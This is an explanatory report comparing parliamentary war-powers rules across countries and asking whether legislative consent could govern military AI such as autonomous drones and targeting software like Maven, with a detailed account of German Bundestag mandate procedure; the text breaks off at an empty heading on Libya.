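# Parliamentary approval of military force as a model for authorizing military AI

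## Three decisions a legislature can control

Parliamentary war powers are a legislature's legal or customary powers over the use of armed force abroad, and they vary widely between countries. The German government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before it sends forces on an armed mission abroad. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report the use of force to Congress and to end it after a set time unless Congress approves. In some other countries the government can decide alone, and parliament can only question ministers or vote them out. Some legislatures also decide whether the armed forces may buy, test or field a particular weapon.

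Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in drones that steer themselves to a target and in software that proposes what to strike. Whether the older consent rules could govern these systems depends first on what a legislature would be consenting to.

### One drone, three decisions

Before a government kills someone with a weapon, it makes three decisions. It decides to use force, by going to war or joining a mission. It decides, often years earlier, to acquire the weapon and put it into service. And someone, usually an officer, decides to use the weapon in a given operation, against a particular target at a particular time.

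The American LUCAS, a cheap armed drone that flies into its target and explodes, shows who normally takes each decision. It was first used in combat in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). President Donald Trump ordered the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026; whether US law let him do so without Congress is in dispute. The Pentagon had already chosen and bought the drone. Congress had some part in this because it approves the defence budget, but officials pick the design, judge the tests and declare a weapon ready. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, then chose the targets and the weapons to use against them, under rules set by the president and the defence secretary.

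Consent to one of these decisions does not carry over to the others. A parliament that sends a frigate to protect merchant shipping has not agreed to arm it with a new missile, and funding armed drones does not authorize a war. Buying a weapon takes months or years, and a government can often spare a few weeks to debate a mission, but an officer with a moving target may have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Legislatures therefore almost never make that last decision themselves, and control it, if at all, through conditions they set beforehand.

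### What a legislature can ask for

A prior consent rule requires the legislature to agree before the government sends forces or fields a weapon, while a notification duty only requires the government to inform the legislature. Both rules need a trigger, the event or act that obliges the government to ask or inform, and much of the practical dispute is about triggers. For example, a government that can describe an operation as training may not have to do either.

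A mandate is the text a parliament approves when it agrees to a mission. It sets the mission's purpose, area, size, means and duration. Its limits on means can allow reconnaissance aircraft but exclude armed ones. Capability approval is consent to a type of weapon or system rather than to a particular mission. The Bundestag's budget committee gives something close to it when it releases a defence contract worth more than 25 million euros. Unlike a mandate, capability approval usually has no fixed end date, so a weapon can outlast the government that asked for it and be used in wars that nobody had in mind at the vote.

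Legislatures first claimed these powers through money. English kings needed Parliament's agreement to the taxes that paid for their wars, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it unlawful to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, because a king with his own army could turn it on his subjects. The US Constitution gave Congress the power to declare war and raise armies, and limited army funding to two years at a time. Later defenders of the vote also appeal to democratic legitimacy, arguing that a decision to kill and to risk soldiers' lives in the name of a whole country should follow a public debate in which elected members go on record with a position.

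Executives answer that debate takes time an ally under attack may not have, and that an open debate reveals to the enemy how many troops are coming and what they may not do. They also object that a commander cannot answer to a committee and a minister at once. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence AI, Trump makes a democratic argument for this last objection. He argues that Americans trust their military because of "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process down to the people who carry out the mission. On that view, voters have already given their consent by electing the president, so a separate vote in the legislature adds delay but no legitimacy. The reply is that voters choose who commands, but an election seldom decides whether to fight a war that nobody had proposed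 at the time.

### Weapons that select, software that proposes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer does not meet this definition, because the officer selected the target. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what the term means.

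One case that fits the definition comes from Ukraine. Drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told *New Scientist* that drones with his technology had killed soldiers with no operator involved. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), he called it a test that nobody took further. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) places the test about two years earlier, says that the drones found and struck their targets themselves after launch, and adds more cautiously that these may have been the first such deaths. The evidence is Kokhanovskyi's own account, and he supplied the technology.

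A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine's forces had used more than 10,000 of one model, the Hornet, against targets inside Russia in about three months (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres and carries an optical tracker that can detect, follow and engage targets autonomously. Whether a loitering munition is autonomous depends on who picks the target, so the same Hornet could be autonomous on one flight and under an operator's control on the next.

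An AI decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or priorities to human decision-makers. Members of the US House Armed Services Committee used broader wording in their draft of the 2027 defence bill, covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven is not a weapon, and a person orders each strike, so a rule about autonomous weapons may not cover it.

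### Ukraine: guidance in the last stretch

Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes in the war between Russia and Ukraine (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those a pilot steers by hand for the whole flight.

AI spread among Ukraine's drones largely as an answer to jamming. Russian transmitters drown out the radio link between pilot and drone, and the drone veers off course. With AI guidance for the final approach, the drone can continue to the target after the pilot loses contact. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for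 Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The technique also lets less skilled operators fly the drones, though the strikes are not especially precise.

Long-range drones operate more autonomously. According to the defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the drone's software navigates without GPS by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below with satellite images that crews load before launch. For the final approach, it switches from manual to autonomous control and searches live video for military equipment.

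Automation has moved fastest in air defence. In 2025 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that fully automated interceptor drones did not yet exist, though Ukraine had partly implemented the idea in some devices (BBC, *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). By June 2026 Ukraine had successfully tested in combat, and was scaling up, a system that automates 95 percent of the interception of Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*). Whether the system counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target. Russia also uses AI-powered drones, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of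 the Ukraine war*).

### Iran: a target list in software

In the American campaign against Iran, the most consequential use of AI was in planning. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the process. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar returns and other intelligence on one map; Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets, and analysts check the labels. A user selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other units that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000.

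Since late 2024, commanders have also been able to use a language model, Anthropic's Claude, inside Maven to draw up lists of, say, radar stations or senior commanders, rank them by importance, and produce new lists once damage reports arrive, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Claude's role in the Iran strikes themselves is less certain because, as RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out, the claim comes from press reporting. In a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data facilities, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped to deliver 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

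US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. It is hard to say how much of that pace Maven explains. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, while *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Use of the software certainly grew, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). AI also helped protect aircrews. One general said it cut the time for threat warnings to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (Washington Institute, 2026).

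Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Critics doubt that this assurance means much at such a pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a strike.

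The argument has centred on a girls' school in Minab, which an American missile destroyed on the first day. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, 120 of them children, while Klare reports more than 170. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary finding was that its maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. O'Connor cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These explanations can all be true, because an outdated map entry does more harm when fewer people have time to question it. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late November, when Iran was still striking American forces in the region.

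### Who says yes at present

American officials approved nearly all of this within their own departments. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that calls for new frontier models, the most capable on the market, to enter service within 30 days of release. It also created a board that can waive non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring, as Kane and Chaudhry explain. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a formal programme with its own place in the budget. In June's White House memorandum, Trump told the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, within 90 days. The memorandum does not mention Congress, although the work depends on money from Congress.

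The most public dispute over limits on military AI was between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic refused a contract that would have permitted "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to CSIS. Whoever was right, they were negotiating by contract a question that a legislature could have settled by law.

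Congress has a role in the Pentagon's next large step, creating a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to run the military's drone programmes, because this requires a statute. The officials in charge planned to confer with Congress by the end of December. But they wrote in a memo of 30 November that if no legislation comes, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

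Most military AI reaches the battlefield because someone inside the executive approved it. Could a legislature give that approval? If so, should it vote when a government decides to use force, when the government acquires and fields an AI system, or when commanders use it in a given operation?

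## Which countries require a vote, and for what

Legislatures have written more law about the first of these decisions, whether to use force, than about the others. Most democracies still leave it to the government. *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn, 2010) surveyed 49 democracies and found that in any year of that period only 30 to 38 percent gave parliament a veto before troops went abroad. In the rest, the government may have to inform parliament or seek its approval after some months, or it may have to do neither.

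The table compares eleven countries' rules for sending forces abroad. It leaves out the older power to declare war, which many parliaments hold but governments now seldom ask them to use.

| Country | Legal basis | What the legislature decides | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Basic Law; Parliamentary Participation Act, 2005 | The Bundestag approves armed deployments in advance | Aid missions armed only for self-defence; approval afterwards in emergencies |
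| Denmark | Constitution, section 19 | The Folketing consents to force against a foreign state | Defence against an attack on Denmark or its forces |
| Sweden | Instrument of Government, chapter 15 | The Riksdag permits deployments, by general law or case by case | Defence of Sweden; obligations the Riksdag has already approved |
| Ireland | Defence Acts | The Dáil approves contingents of more than 12 | Smaller contingents; some non-combat purposes |
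| Turkey | Constitution, Article 92 | The Grand National Assembly authorizes sending forces abroad and hosting foreign ones | Treaty requirements; "international courtesy"; sudden attack during a recess |
| Spain | Organic Law 5/2005, Article 17 | The Congress of Deputies authorizes missions abroad | Defence of Spain or the national interest; approval afterwards in extreme urgency |
| Japan | Security laws of 2015 | The Diet approves defence operations and support for foreign forces | Approval afterwards in emergencies, for some operations |
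| Netherlands | Constitution, Article 100 | No formal vote; the government informs parliament in advance | Compelling reasons; national and alliance defence |
| France | Constitution, Article 35 | Parliament authorizes operations that last beyond four months | No vote during the first four months |
| United Kingdom | Custom | No legal power; the Commons expects a debate first | Emergencies |
| United States | Constitution; War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Congress approves hostilities that last beyond 60 days | Congress may extend the period |

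### Consent before departure

The German government must ask the Bundestag for approval if soldiers will take part in armed action or are expected to. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this duty from the constitution in 1994, and the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Parliamentary Participation Act) has regulated it since 2005. In *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, a commission at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH adds that the court ruled in 2009 that European integration cannot override the duty. The duty also applies to NATO missions. A separate article of the constitution covers an attack on Germany itself.

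Section 19 of Denmark's 1953 constitution forbids the government to use military force against a foreign state without the consent of parliament, the Folketing, unless Denmark or its forces come under armed attack. If the government relies on this exception, it must submit its decision to the Folketing immediately. Read literally, the section would not require a vote for a peacekeeping mission that the host country has invited, because it covers force against a state.

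Under Sweden's constitution, the government can send forces abroad to fulfil an international obligation that the Riksdag, the parliament, has approved, or under a law that sets the conditions in advance, as happens with traditional peacekeeping. Otherwise it must ask the Riksdag to approve the particular mission. The first route has mattered more since March 2024, when Sweden joined NATO under a treaty the Riksdag had approved. It is debatable whether that treaty would let a government send troops to defend an ally without a further vote, because its mutual defence clause leaves each member to choose its own response.

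In Turkey, the Grand National Assembly must authorize both sending Turkish forces abroad and stationing foreign forces in the country. It used the second power in 2003 to refuse American troops passage to Iraq. Few parliaments have so clear a say over foreign troops. But Article 92 of the constitution exempts cases required by treaties or "international courtesy", and because Turkey belongs to NATO, the treaty exception could be broad. The president can also act alone if Turkey is suddenly attacked while the Assembly is not in session.

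Spain adopted its rule in 2005, two years after its government had supported the invasion of Iraq. The government must consult the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, and obtain its authorization for operations abroad that are not directly related to the defence of Spain or the national interest. An accelerated procedure covers missions that require a quick response, and in extreme urgency the government may act first and seek ratification as soon as possible. The national interest exception weakens the rule, because the government first judges whether a mission serves that interest, and almost any mission could be said to serve it.

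Japan's pacifist constitution long kept its forces out of other countries' wars. Security laws passed in 2015 by the Diet, Japan's parliament, allow the country to use force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's own survival. The government needs the Diet's approval beforehand, or afterwards in an emergency. The rule is stricter for supplying foreign forces that are responding to a threat to international peace, although this is a much milder activity. The government must get approval first, even in an emergency, and again if the mission lasts more than two years. Each house must try to vote within seven days. The stricter rule makes some sense, since a refuelling mission can usually wait a week. An earlier law, passed in 2001 to support the American campaign in Afghanistan, let the government begin a mission and seek approval within 20 days. The defence minister can authorize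 Japanese forces, without a vote in the Diet, to protect the ships and aircraft of the United States and other partners engaged in activities that contribute to Japan's defence.

### Ireland's triple lock

Ireland is rewriting its "triple lock" rule on peace support operations. According to a minister's answer to the Oireachtas (2025), the Irish parliament, the United Nations must mandate the operation, the government must approve it, and the Dáil, the lower house, must pass a resolution. The rule applies only when the government wants to send more than 12 people (Burne, *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71*, 2026).

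The Irish government objects to the UN condition. Its press release *Tanaiste secures government approval to reform the triple lock* presents the reform as a way to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing Irish decisions. A recent case strengthened the government's argument. According to the national broadcaster RTÉ, defence minister Helen McEntee told cabinet colleagues that Ireland had withdrawn from Operation IRINI, a European naval mission against arms smuggling in the Mediterranean, because the Security Council's mandate had lapsed.

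The bill that McEntee brought forward removes the requirement for a UN mandate and keeps the other two conditions. Under the proposals in the Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), Irish troops could join forces led by the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) or another regional body. The force would have to keep or enforce peace or prevent conflict, and it would have to respect the UN Charter.

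The bill also weakens the requirement for Dáil approval, which is separate from Security Council approval. Without a Dáil vote, the government could send up to 50 people, enough for a platoon with its communications and transport. It could also send soldiers without a vote to evacuate civilians, protect office-holders in dangerous places or guard embassies, as long as the cabinet approves each case. As now, a contingent relieving one the Dáil has approved would need no new vote. Troops could also still travel abroad to assemble with the international force before the Dáil decides, but they could not deploy with it until the resolution passes.

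Irish law contains a limited form of capability approval. The government needs the Dáil's consent to join certain projects of the European Defence Agency, which helps EU states develop military equipment together. The bill keeps that vote but changes the projects' required purpose from improving capabilities for UN missions to improving them for the wider range of forces that Ireland could now join.

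On 21 October 2026 the Dáil backed the bill in principle by 79 votes to 71 (Quilty, *Irish Government wins Dáil vote to scrap Triple Lock*, 2026). Opposition parties wanted a referendum. Willie O'Dea, a former defence minister in the governing party Fianna Fáil, proposed a compromise that would require approval from the UN General Assembly but not the Security Council (Loughlin, *Foreign affairs minister to consider amendment to triple lock legislation*, 2026). Existing law already accepts a mandate from either body. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so O'Dea's version would keep a UN condition while meeting the government's main complaint.

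On 3 December, O'Dea said the planned amendments had reassured him and that he would support the bill (The Irish Times, *O’Dea confirms he will support Government’s plan to overhaul triple lock*, 2026). McNally (2026) reported the same day, in *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill*, that 12 of the party's members of the Dáil would vote for it.

### Information, late votes and custom

Article 100 of the Dutch constitution, in force since 2000, requires the government to inform parliament before using the armed forces to maintain or promote the international legal order, including for humanitarian aid in an armed conflict. The government does not formally need parliament's consent. If compelling reasons prevent advance notice, it must inform parliament as soon as possible afterwards. The article does not cover the defence of the kingdom or its allies. This notification duty is unusually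 useful because members learn of the plan while they can still object and, as a last resort, bring down the government.

In France the president and government decide whether to start a military operation. Since a constitutional reform in 2008, Article 35 has required the government to inform parliament within three days of the start and state its objectives, which parliament may debate but not vote on. If the operation lasts more than four months, the government needs parliament's authorization to continue. By then French soldiers may have taken casualties and allies may depend on them. The article does not require further votes, however long the operation lasts.

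British ministers send forces abroad under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch. In 2011 the government acknowledged a convention that the House of Commons should have the chance to debate the matter before it commits troops, except in an emergency. The convention has no basis in statute, so ministers decide when it applies.

American presidents have similar freedom at the outset. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours when forces enter hostilities, enter another country equipped for combat, or substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already there. The second trigger exempts deployments solely for supply, replacement, repair or training. Only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the 60-day limit, and Wagner and colleagues note that presidents have rarely cited that trigger. Much of the law's effect therefore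 depends on the president, whom it was meant to restrain.

Other governments have still more freedom. In 2003 Australia's prime minister, John Howard, announced his country's part in the Iraq war right after the cabinet approved it. He then asked parliament to endorse the decision, but made clear that the deployment did not depend on the vote. Poland's government must notify parliament immediately, and South Africa's must do so within days. These duties prevent secret deployments, but parliament learns of a deployment only after the troops have left.

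### What the exceptions let through

Almost every consent rule leaves out some uses of force. The broadest gap is in constitutions that give parliament a say only over declarations of war. Wagner and colleagues list nine countries with this arrangement between 1989 and 2004, including Australia, Poland and Portugal. This power mattered a great deal when states declared their wars, but they now rarely do, so a parliament can hold it for decades without being asked to vote.

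An international mandate can be an added condition for using force or a reason to skip the parliamentary vote. Ireland and Austria required a request or mandate from an international body in addition to parliamentary consent. Hungary instead exempted NATO and EU missions from the vote, and Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia had similar exceptions. The argument for these exemptions is that a government is less likely to misuse its army inside an alliance. But these countries conducted most of their military operations through alliances, so their parliaments kept a veto only over kinds of operations that rarely took place.

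Exemptions for small missions weaken the rule less, and anyone can check whether a mission qualifies. The Swiss parliament need not approve a deployment of fewer than 100 soldiers that lasts less than three weeks. But headcount is a rough guide to risk, since a small team can do great harm. Other exemptions depend on a mission's purpose and cover work that lawmakers expect to be uncontroversial. Macedonia, for example, exempts humanitarian operations.

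Emergency clauses let governments send troops before parliament votes. In Austria, the chancellor and the ministers concerned can do so if they agree unanimously, but parliament's main committee can cancel the mission within two weeks. For some operations, the Czech and Slovak governments had 60 days before they needed a vote. Withdrawal becomes harder with every week, so a parliament that would have refused a mission may sensibly let it continue to spare the country and its allies a sudden retreat.

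### Scoring parliaments

ParlCon, the dataset that Wagner and colleagues built from their survey, records for each country and year whether parliament could veto a planned deployment before the troops left. It counts a country as having this power only if the veto covered all military operations, with at most minor exceptions. It therefore classifies the United States as having no veto, because Congress can only end deployments the president has begun. It classifies countries that exempt NATO missions the same way.

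The dataset covers 616 combinations of country and year. It includes states that scored 9 or 10 on the Polity index, a scale of how democratic a country is, and leaves out those without armed forces or wide recognition. The coding is based on constitutions and laws and on what governments did. Cases where the people involved disagreed about the rule, as in Italy throughout the period, are recorded as inconclusive.

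Twenty-one of the 49 parliaments had a veto at some point. The rules seldom changed, and most changes removed the veto. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia abolished it as they prepared to join NATO, and only Cyprus introduced one. The reason for the abolitions cannot be determined from the dataset. The alliance may have pressed for faster decisions, or governments may have used accession as an excuse to escape parliamentary control. The type of democracy does not determine whether a parliament has a veto either. Papua New Guinea, with a British-style parliament, had one, while Norway, a more consensus-based democracy, did not.

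Governments also appeared to obey these rules. Wagner and colleagues found one clear violation, in 2004, when Chile sent troops to Haiti without the approval its law required. But this finding covers only deployments that met the legal trigger, so it would not include an operation that a government had kept outside the rule by calling it something else.

*Parliamentary War Powers* (Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, 2010) covers the 25 states that were in the EU or about to join it in spring 2003. The study drew on laws, parliamentary rules of procedure and a questionnaire to each parliament. It examined parliaments' powers to legislate and fund, to investigate, to force a public debate, and to dismiss ministers. Its classification put the power to approve a deployment first and had five classes.

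| Class | What parliament can do | Parliaments in spring 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Approve every use of force in advance | Austria, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovenia |
| Strong | Approve in advance, with exceptions | Denmark, Ireland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| Medium | Demand withdrawal afterwards | Czech Republic, Slovakia |
| Weak | Receive notice of deployments | Belgium, Poland, Portugal, Spain |
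| Very weak | None of these | Cyprus, France, Greece, United Kingdom |

The classification was meant to test whether parliaments restrain governments from war, using the invasion of Iraq as the case. Thirteen of the 15 countries with parliaments in the top two classes sent no forces, compared with six of the other ten. This fits the theory that parliaments pass voters' reluctance to go to war on to their governments, but the numbers are small and some cases fit poorly. The Danish parliament approved naval forces although most Danes were opposed. In Britain, Tony Blair asked for a vote that the law did not require, and won it.

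The two surveys overlap on 21 countries, and for 2003 they agree on 18 if Dieterich and colleagues' top two classes count as having a veto. They disagree on Italy, Slovenia and the Netherlands. ParlCon records no veto for the Dutch parliament because it has only a right to information, while Dieterich and colleagues place it in their second-highest class. Wagner and colleagues themselves observe that a duty to consult can grow into a practice of giving parliament the final say, so either coding of the Netherlands could be correct, depending on whether the coder follows the legal text or the practice.

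A parliament may also hold a legal veto that it never uses, because in most parliamentary systems the majority exists to keep the government in office. Wagner and colleagues accept that members need staff, information and the will to use them, as well as legal authority. Party discipline has limits, though. When Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the Bundestag's 2001 vote on Afghanistan to a vote of confidence, some coalition members still refused to support the deployment.

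A yes-or-no code also misses changes in degree. Ireland's bill would end the Dáil's vote on a 40-person mission, but it would probably not change the country's ParlCon score, because Switzerland counts as having a veto with a threshold higher than 50. The scores are also old. Dieterich and colleagues warned in 2010 that Hungary's parliament had become much weaker since 2003 and those of France and Spain much stronger.

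Neither survey scores what conditions a parliament can attach to its consent, which is a more serious omission when the question is about weapons. A parliament that can only accept or reject a mission gets the same score for its veto as one that can write limits on weapons into the mandate.

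## How a mandate is drafted, debated and approved

Germany has the most fully codified of these consent systems. Its law requires the government to write down a mission's limits before the Bundestag votes, so German mandates show how far parliamentary consent can constrain how soldiers fight.

### A court's rule and a parliament's law

After the Cold War, the Christian Democrats wanted German soldiers to join peace and security missions abroad, while the Greens and much of the Social Democratic Party were sceptical. On 12 July 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on cases about German crews on NATO surveillance aircraft over Bosnia, warships in the Adriatic and troops in Somalia. It held that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, permits such missions, but that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance. Wagner (2017), in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary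 Control of Military Missions*, credits the ruling with calming the dispute, since the government won on the main question and parliament gained a veto.

The judges derived this requirement from the Basic Law's provisions on the armed forces taken together, since no single article states it, and from a tradition of parliamentary control that they traced back to 1918. Many constitutional lawyers found this reading of history bold. The judges wanted to keep the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, from coming under the control of the executive alone, and called it a "parliamentary army". Because the rule is constitutional, a government cannot remove it with an ordinary majority in the Bundestag.

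For more than ten years, the ruling alone governed practice. The governing Social Democrats and Greens then passed the Parliamentary Participation Act against the votes of the Christian Democrats, the Liberals and the radical left, and it took effect in 2005. The Act's test is whether soldiers can be expected to take part in armed action, and a mere possibility of fighting is not enough. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), on surveillance flights over Turkey, the Federal Constitutional Court required a concrete expectation of fighting.

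The Act exempts planning and preparation, so the government can move forces close to a mission before the vote. In June 2026, according to ntv's *Deutsche Marine ist für möglichen Hormus-Einsatz im Roten Meer* (2026), about 140 German soldiers had passed the Suez Canal on their way to help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz, although the Bundestag had not yet approved a mission there. Moving early saves time if the Bundestag agrees, but it also makes a refusal more awkward because the ships are already most of the way there.

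### Seven things a request must state

The government must send its request in good time before the mission begins. The Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry), lists seven things the request must state. The table shows them for the first German mandate in Operation Aspides, the EU naval mission that protects merchant ships from Yemen's Houthi militia. The details come from the government's request, printed as the Bundestag's *Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2024), from a Bundeswehr brochure, and from *Einsatz der Bundeswehr im Roten Meer*, a summary on the watchdog site abgeordnetenwatch.

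| Required item | Operation Aspides, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Task | Secure trade routes and protect crews from Houthi attacks |
| Area | The straits of Bab al-Mandab and Hormuz; international waters from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf |
| Legal basis | EU decision of 8 February 2024; UN Security Council resolutions; the Basic Law's article on collective security |
| Maximum number of soldiers | 700 |
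| Capabilities | Naval forces; Germany sent the frigate *Hessen* |
| Duration | Until the end of February 2025 |
| Cost | About 55.9 million euros in extra spending |

Some parts of a mandate bind the government more tightly than others. The number of soldiers is a maximum, while the cost is an estimate. The area of deployment can be loosely worded. In 2016 the government asked to extend the German mission against the Islamic State group. Its request, quoted by parliament's research service, placed the deployment "primarily" in and above the group's area of operations (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2017), which left room to operate elsewhere.

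A commission under Volker Rühe, a former defence minister, reviewed the system in 2014 and 2015. In the Bundestag's *Abschlussbericht der Kommission* (2015), the commission urged the government to draft troop ceilings, areas and capabilities more flexibly, so that it could respond to events during a mission. A major change to a mission otherwise needs a new vote. The advice is practical, but under a looser mandate the Bundestag decides less when it votes.

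### One request, 36 days

Germany's renewal of its part in Operation IRINI, the EU mission against arms smuggling to Libya, shows the usual process. According to *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Gräßle and colleagues, 2025), the cabinet decided on the renewal on 8 October 2025. The cabinet asked for up to 300 soldiers until 30 November 2026 at the latest.

The Bundestag normally debates a request twice, referring it to committees after the first debate. The foreign affairs committee takes the lead, other committees advise it, and the budget committee reports on the cost. The budget report and the lead committee's recommendation to the plenary, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2025), are both dated 5 November. The plenary then extended the mission by roll call. Members may explain their vote on the record, and the Green member Emmerich (2025) wrote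 in *Persönliche Erklärung des Abgeordneten Marcel Emmerich* that hardly any question touches a member's conscience so directly. His statement is dated 13 November, which puts the vote 36 days after the cabinet's decision.

Most of that time was spent waiting. The Bundestag sits in only about 20 weeks a year, and sitting weeks can be several weeks apart. The debates are short. In June 2026, the Bundestag set aside 30 minutes to debate the final renewal of the Lebanon mission (Hausding 2026, *Letztmalige Verlängerung des Bundeswehreinsatzes im Libanon*).

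The Bundestag can accept or reject a request, but the Act forbids it to amend one. A member who would support a mission with fewer troops, or without a particular weapon, cannot put that version to a vote. The ban has a good reason, since the government has often negotiated the mission with allies and amendments in plenary could undo the plan. Anyone who wants different terms therefore has to secure them before the cabinet adopts the text.

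Members of the governing parties have the best chance of doing so. Wagner argues that governments want broad majorities for deployments and will often change a mission's terms or size to get them. Ministers would then request only what they know members will accept, which would explain why the Bundestag never rejects a request. The political scientist Klaus Brummer attributes the approvals to the majority's loyalty to its own government. Both accounts predict an unbroken run of approvals, so the voting record can't be used to choose between them. Comparing early drafts with the final requests might settle the question, but ministers and members bargain in private.

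### Small missions, renewals and recall

The Act provides a simplified procedure for missions of low intensity and scope. The government explains why the mission qualifies, and the Bundestag's president circulates the request. The Bundestag is deemed to have consented unless a parliamentary group or five percent of members ask for a debate within seven days. The procedure is meant for cases such as a reconnaissance party armed only for self-defence, or a single officer on exchange with an allied army.

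The procedure is rarely used. By 2015 the Bundestag had approved only four requests this way, all renewals of missions in Darfur and Sudan. Because silence counts as approval, the Left Party, which opposes deployments on principle, was unwilling to let requests pass without debate. Its predecessor had announced while the Bundestag was still debating the Act that it would always demand a full debate. So the Bundestag voted on a contribution to a UN mission in Liberia with a limit of five soldiers. In June 2026 a renewal for up to 50 soldiers in Bosnia was on its agenda, according to *Abstimmung über Fortführung des Bosnien-Einsatzes der Bundeswehr* (Hausding, 2026). Under Ireland's bill, a contingent of that size would not need a vote.

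This thorough procedure can discourage minor deployments. The government told the Rühe commission that it had dropped a few of them because a full procedure seemed out of proportion, mostly after short-notice requests from the UN. The Bundestag never refused these missions, and they appear in no voting record.

German mandates expire, so the government must return to the Bundestag to continue a mission, whereas a French government needs parliament's approval only once. The Act sets no maximum length, but the usual term is 12 to 14 months, or about six if the UN has authorized the mission for only that long. The Bundestag voted 18 times on the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. If the government asks for a renewal, the mission remains lawful until two sitting days after members receive the request, so a slightly late vote does not leave soldiers abroad without a legal mandate.

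The Bundestag can also revoke its consent while a mission is under way, but it cannot order a deployment that the government does not want. According to an older paper by the Bundestag's research service, the government may end an approved mission at any time.

### The evacuation from Libya

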